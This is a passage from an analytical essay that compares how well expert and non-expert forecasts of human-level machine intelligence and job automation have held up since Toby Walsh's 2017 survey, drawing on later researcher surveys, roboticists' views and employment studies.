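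Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI, partly to find out whether people who believed in "embodied systems", meaning AI with a body, expected it to take longer. About 35% of respondents chose embodied systems, and only 4% chose robotics. Their choices had no relevant correlation with the dates they predicted. However, people who believe intelligence needs a body are not necessarily roboticists, and a poll of 170 people could easily miss a modest effect.

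### Later surveys

Recent surveys have been much larger but have not separated out roboticists. For their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues expanded from two publication venues to six and received 2,778 responses. The new venues included AAAI and IJCAI, the conferences from which Walsh had drawn his AI experts. The date by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance differed by only a quarter of a year between the original venues and the new ones.

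Respondents from different venues also agreed closely about physical tasks. Their dates differed by less than three months for folding laundry, assembling any LEGO set from instructions, and working as a surgeon or a truck driver. The largest difference, 6.3 years, was for the full automation of labour, which was forecast to be 93 years away. Individual answers to that question varied widely.

This helps with one of the problems in the 2016 comparison, because it suggests that machine learning authors and the wider AI community hold similar views. It is less useful for assessing Walsh's claim about roboticists, since none of the six venues is devoted to robotics. Some respondents surely work on robots, and Grace and colleagues asked which area of AI each person had worked in longest, but they used the answers to project progress in that area and give no HLMI dates by area.

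The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports a similar result from its expert panel, with no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. Roboticists are not one of the categories. The institute has since asked the panel a round of questions about robotics, but its question about artificial general intelligence covers only non-physical work, so a computer scientist and a roboticist could give the same date for it and still disagree about when machines will replace plumbers.

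### Roboticists' caution and recent robots

There is no newer survey of the field, so the best-known evidence of roboticists' views comes from individuals who speak in public, several of whom are cautious. One is Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot makers iRobot and Rethink Robotics and once ran MIT's AI laboratory. He warns on his website that people without a technical background confuse ongoing research with hype that it will change everything, which he thinks it very rarely does.

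Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, objects more specifically that training robots for real-world tasks is an order of magnitude harder than training generative AI on text scraped from the web, according to Design World's *Robotics Handbook 2025* (2025). The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) also treats the supply of high-quality training data as one of the main limits on how fast robots improve.

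Fortune (2025) reported similar doubts at a conference held to promote humanoid robots. Cosima du Pasquier, whose company Haptica Robotics works on giving robots a sense of touch, said there that the humanoid field "has a very, very big hill to climb".

These are individual opinions, and journalists may seek out sceptics to contrast with the companies selling robots. The opinions also don't amount to a forecast that robots will stay rare. In Tech Edition's *Future humanoid robots may feature unconventional designs, an expert says*, Brooks expects humanoids to be widespread within 15 years, though he thinks they will look like neither today's prototypes nor people, and might have eyes near the waist to see the ground better. He doubts the current designs more than the eventual market, so a roboticist with his views could reasonably have marked quite a few manual jobs as at risk of automation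 in Walsh's survey.

Robots have meanwhile improved. Carmakers including BMW and Mercedes-Benz have tested humanoid robots in their factories, and Fortune reported that a walking robot version of Olaf, the snowman from Disney's *Frozen*, was due to roam theme parks in Hong Kong and Paris from early 2026. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review describes humanoids as promising for specialised industrial and healthcare roles. But a specialised role is much narrower than a whole occupation, and Fortune put general-purpose robots that are productive in a workplace or home further off.

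Language models partly answer Goldberg's argument about data. In 2023 Google DeepMind introduced RT-2, a model trained on text and images from the web as well as on recordings of robots at work. It could follow some instructions that the recordings had not covered, so some of what a model learns from the web carries over to controlling a robot. But the web data did not teach it new movements, and better models do not remove the limits of the hardware. *Robotics and Embodied Intelligence*, published by GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tracks emerging science, puts the expected major breakthroughs in robot hardware another 15 years away.

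Language models that control robots, such as RT-2, also make Walsh's two groups harder to separate. In 2017 he could recruit roboticists from one set of conferences and AI researchers from another and treat them as separate fields. Anyone who repeated his comparison now would have to decide which group the people who build these models belong to.

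## Whose forecasts have held up better

Walsh asked respondents whether machines would take over each of 70 occupations within twenty years, by about 2037. As of December 2026, fewer than ten of those years have passed, and people still work in all 70. This is little evidence for either group's accuracy, because the survey did not ask when in that period machines would take over each job. On average, the experts predicted that machines would take over 30.4 occupations, and the non-experts 36.5. The experts' average will be closer if the true number in 2037 is 33 or lower, and the non-experts' if it is 34 or higher. If machines have taken over hardly any by then, both groups will have been badly wrong, the experts slightly less so.

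The dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) are harder to score. Machines can't yet do most professions as well as a typical person, if only because so many jobs require manual work. The typical non-expert gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2026, and so a 90% chance of not arriving by then. The typical AI expert, who gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2035, would presumably have put the chance of it not arriving by 2026 at about 95%. Someone who trusted the two forecasts equally in 2017 should now favour the experts by about 51 to 49.

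The arrival of HLMI soon would be much stronger evidence about which group forecast better than its absence for a few more years. Linear interpolation between each group's median dates puts the chance of HLMI by 2030 at 22% for the non-experts and 7% for the AI experts, so its arrival by then would favour the non-experts by about three to one. If HLMI still hasn't arrived by 2039, that will favour the experts by only about 1.7 to one.

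### Walsh's advice in 2018

The advice Walsh drew from the survey is easier to assess. He concluded that technical obstacles might give society more time to prepare for automation than the public feared. He also wanted to dampen public expectations, because AI funding had collapsed before, in so-called AI winters, when progress fell short of people's hopes. He still recommended using machines to assist workers, where possible, instead of replacing them.

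The promise of extra time came mostly from the HLMI dates, since the groups differed by only about six occupations. But going by the experts' 10% dates, a government that wanted to be ready for a one-in-ten chance of machines matching people at most professions had 16 to 18 years, rather than the 45 suggested by their 50% dates.

The feared AI winter has not come. In July 2025, Walsh wrote in *Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?* that nobody had ever bet so heavily on a single technology, and that the investment was paying off. High expectations seem to have attracted money so far. A crash could still follow. *Build God, then we'll talk* (2026), The Point's review of his latest book, *God AI*, lists a wasteful investment bubble among the problems Walsh covers.

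### How an even chance became a prediction

Walsh took the title of his 2018 book, *2062: The World that AI Made*, from the survey. According to a Mal Warwick on Books review, 2062 is the year by which the experts saw a 50% chance of machines as smart as humans, and the book gives 2112 as their 90% date. The journal paper gives neither year because it reports the AI experts and roboticists separately. Averaging the two groups' medians, weighted by group size, gives 2062.3 and 2112.0, so the book's dates evidently describe the combined group. The review's figure of 500 AI professionals doesn't match the paper's 301.

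An even chance of HLMI by 2062 means that it is just as likely to come later or never, but publicity and news coverage soon left this out. In August 2018, UNSW's book publicity, *Humanity confronts a defining question* (2018), said that according to the experts the feat "will be achieved in the year 2062". When Walsh spoke at Sydney's Festival of Dangerous Ideas, UNSW attributed the date to him under the headline "AI will match human intelligence by 2062 claims UNSW expert", though the article doesn't quote him giving that date. A news agency picked up the story, and Business Standard's *AI will match human intelligence by 2062* presented it as an expert's prediction that AI would match people on adaptability, creativity and emotional intelligence.

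The milestone had changed as well as the probability, since Walsh had asked about professions, not emotional intelligence. Both university pieces also report him as saying that the future is not fixed, which is in tension with giving a date for it. He openly doubted job forecasts in the book too, and the review quotes him as writing that "we have no real idea about the number of jobs at risk".

### What Walsh has said since

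Walsh's later statements suggest that he now expects human-level AI sooner, although he has not named a new year. In his book *2062* he wrote of the smart AI "we will likely have in fifty or 100 years' time", or roughly 2068 to 2118. By July 2025 he thought it reasonable to suppose that AI would match human intelligence within our children's lifetime, and that we should entertain the possibility of this happening in our own. He also cited much earlier dates from company leaders, such as Elon Musk's 2026 and Nvidia chief Jensen Huang's 2029, and Yann LeCun's view that it would take several more decades.

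The first of those statements is compatible with the 2018 survey, because a child's lifetime could easily run past 2100. The second is a change of tone more than a forecast. The reviewer in The Point reports a stronger claim, that in *God AI* Walsh expects smarter-than-human AI "probably within this lifetime", but this is a paraphrase.

Walsh has changed his view more clearly on how much time society has. He told a writers' festival in 2025 that the Industrial Revolution took about 50 years and that he expected AI to cause disruption on a similar scale "but much quicker", according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Toby Walsh on the AI singularity*. That is hard to reconcile with the reassurance he gave in 2018.

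### The case that experts were too cautious

Other researchers' forecasts have moved in the same direction. AI Impacts has asked published AI researchers three times about both its strict version of HLMI and the full automation of labour. Grace and colleagues give these 50% dates:

| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
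| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier in little more than a year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The date by which researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance moved from 2029 to 2027. Researchers who expected machines to do every task by 2047 would presumably have given an earlier date for Walsh's easier milestone.

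Forecasts for individual tasks changed less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 had earlier forecast dates in the second survey and 11 had later ones, with an average shift of one year. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016, 15 now had later dates, which may mean the earlier researchers were too optimistic.

Some of that slippage may come from the method. Grace and colleagues kept old tasks in the survey even if AI could already do them, and their fitted curves start at the survey date, so a task AI could do by 2021 would still get a future date. A commenter on the forum post *The case for AGI by 2030* complains that the 2023 respondents put simple Python programming at 2025, even though AI could probably do it already. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the 2016 forecasts with what happened. AI became good enough to win the World Series of Poker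 in 2019, the forecast year, and could explain its moves in a computer game in 2022, four years ahead of the forecast.

Walsh's reasons for caution about language have held up poorly, though his doubts about robot manipulation have fared better. In 2018 he counted language understanding among the field's unsolved problems and wrote that programs could produce short news reports but had "a long way to go" before they could write long and detailed technical documents. By 2026 language models were routinely writing long technical documents. In the Walsroder Zeitung's *KI-Experte Toby Walsh* in August 2026, Walsh said that he uses AI to work through scientific literature and to help with proofs, and that he tells his university's vice-chancellor that scientists who don't use it won't be competitive.

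Some people in the industry also say they underestimated the pace. Ganglani (2026), in *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%*, reports that Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, found that language models and agents had advanced faster than he predicted. Lee now calls 40% of jobs "a very conservative estimate". He sells AI, so his estimate should be discounted somewhat.

### The case for caution about occupations

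Even in 2023, researchers gave the automation of every occupation a 50% chance only by 2116, which makes Walsh's experts look bold. But this forecast contradicts the one for HLMI. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could do all or nearly all occupations.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. They note that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The full-automation question also came after questions about four specific jobs and a request to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job probably leads people to give later dates. The same community produced both 2047 and 2116, so anyone who cites one date to show whether caution was right also has to account for the other.

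The forecasts for four jobs are better evidence. Although experts had become more impressed by AI in general, researchers in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople than researchers had given in 2016. They gave an earlier date only for AI researchers.

Chris McComb of Carnegie Mellon University told Computerworld that it was "extremely" unlikely that all occupations would be automatable by 2037. This is true, but it doesn't count against Walsh's non-experts, who on average picked about half of the occupations on the list.

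The non-experts' answers look better every year if taking over an occupation means that machines can do most of the work. If it means that employers no longer need people in the job, progress on tasks isn't enough to show that those answers were right, because workers can spend more time on whatever machines do badly, and cheaper work can attract more customers.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and skilled forecasters to suppose that AI would surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even then, the experts expected 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62%. They attributed about half of the fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. They disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast it would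 arrive. These numbers are speculative because nobody has seen an economy with AI this capable.

The evidence on employment is mixed so far. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Danish researchers found a similar decline among young workers, but it was no larger where firms had adopted generative AI, which suggests that something else may be responsible. Another study found that the overall mix of occupations was broadly stable.

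People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still agree that ability at tasks is not enough to automate jobs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because current models lack important learning abilities. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan is much more sceptical of sudden change. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects future jobs to be radically different.

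### Technical writers and economists

The expert majority's forecast is probably weakest for technical writing, which 31% of the experts and 54% of the non-experts put at risk. The Oxford group also classed it as at risk, with a probability of 89% in their model. Walsh disagreed, citing an official projection of 10–14% growth over a decade and computers' difficulty with long documents.

A model can now draft a manual from a product's specifications or source code, so the length of the document is no longer the obstacle. The writer still has to ask engineers what the specifications omit, try the product, and take responsibility for mistakes. One person could do this for several products, so the occupation could shrink a great deal before it is fully automated. Walsh told the Walsroder Zeitung that he doesn't use AI to write his speeches because writing is thinking and because he can't stand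 AI's stylistic habits, but a company producing a dishwasher manual has less reason to share those concerns.

The case of economists, where the shares were 12% and 39%, is less clear. The Oxford group had labelled the job safe, but their model gave it a 43% chance of automation, which Walsh questioned. He also cited projected employment growth of 5–9%.

AI can already do much of an economist's routine work, such as summarising research, writing statistical code and drafting reports. In the slowest of Karger and colleagues' scenarios for 2030, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student. But economists also have to decide which questions are worth asking and whether the data can answer them, and they advise people who want someone to hold accountable. If people are still doing that work in 2037, most respondents in both groups will have been right.

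Employment figures alone can't settle either case. The number of economists could rise while machines do more of the work, or fall because governments cut their research budgets. Karger and colleagues describe the Oxford study's framework as still the standard baseline for classifying jobs by exposure to automation, although it predates generative AI. Models that write and draw have since made originality a much weaker barrier to automation than manual dexterity, so jobs that looked safe in 2013 because they needed originality should be reassessed.

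### Whether the non-experts had better reasons

The researchers' forecast of 2047 is much closer to the non-experts' 2039 than the experts' 2061 was, although the definitions differ. This does not necessarily mean that the readers of The Conversation understood something the experts missed.

The jobs they disagreed about give this idea some support. Six of the ten with the largest gaps involve working mainly with text and figures, such as economist and law clerk, and language models have since made the most progress in that kind of work. But the ten also include surgeon and civil engineer. Walsh didn't ask anyone for reasons, so a reader could tick "technical writer" without any idea of how a machine would learn to write.

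Other members of the public gave forecasts that were too early. The Americans whom Zhang and Dafoe surveyed in 2018 gave a 50% chance of HLMI, under a stricter definition, by 2026. If laypeople's forecasts vary that widely, one group's may prove accurate by luck.

The experts changed their forecasts after seeing systems that did not exist in early 2017. Forecasters should respond to new evidence this way, and it doesn't make the experts' earlier view unreasonable given the evidence they had. Showing that the non-experts reasoned better would require a record of what they expected to drive progress, or of how accurate their other forecasts were.

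The researchers also have not converged on an answer known to be right. They may have overreacted to ChatGPT, and experts in 2026 still disagree widely. The expert panel's median date for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century, was 2050. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November debate hosted by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, while Daniel Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. The non-experts' date of 2039 falls within that range, but so would almost any date in the next quarter of a century.
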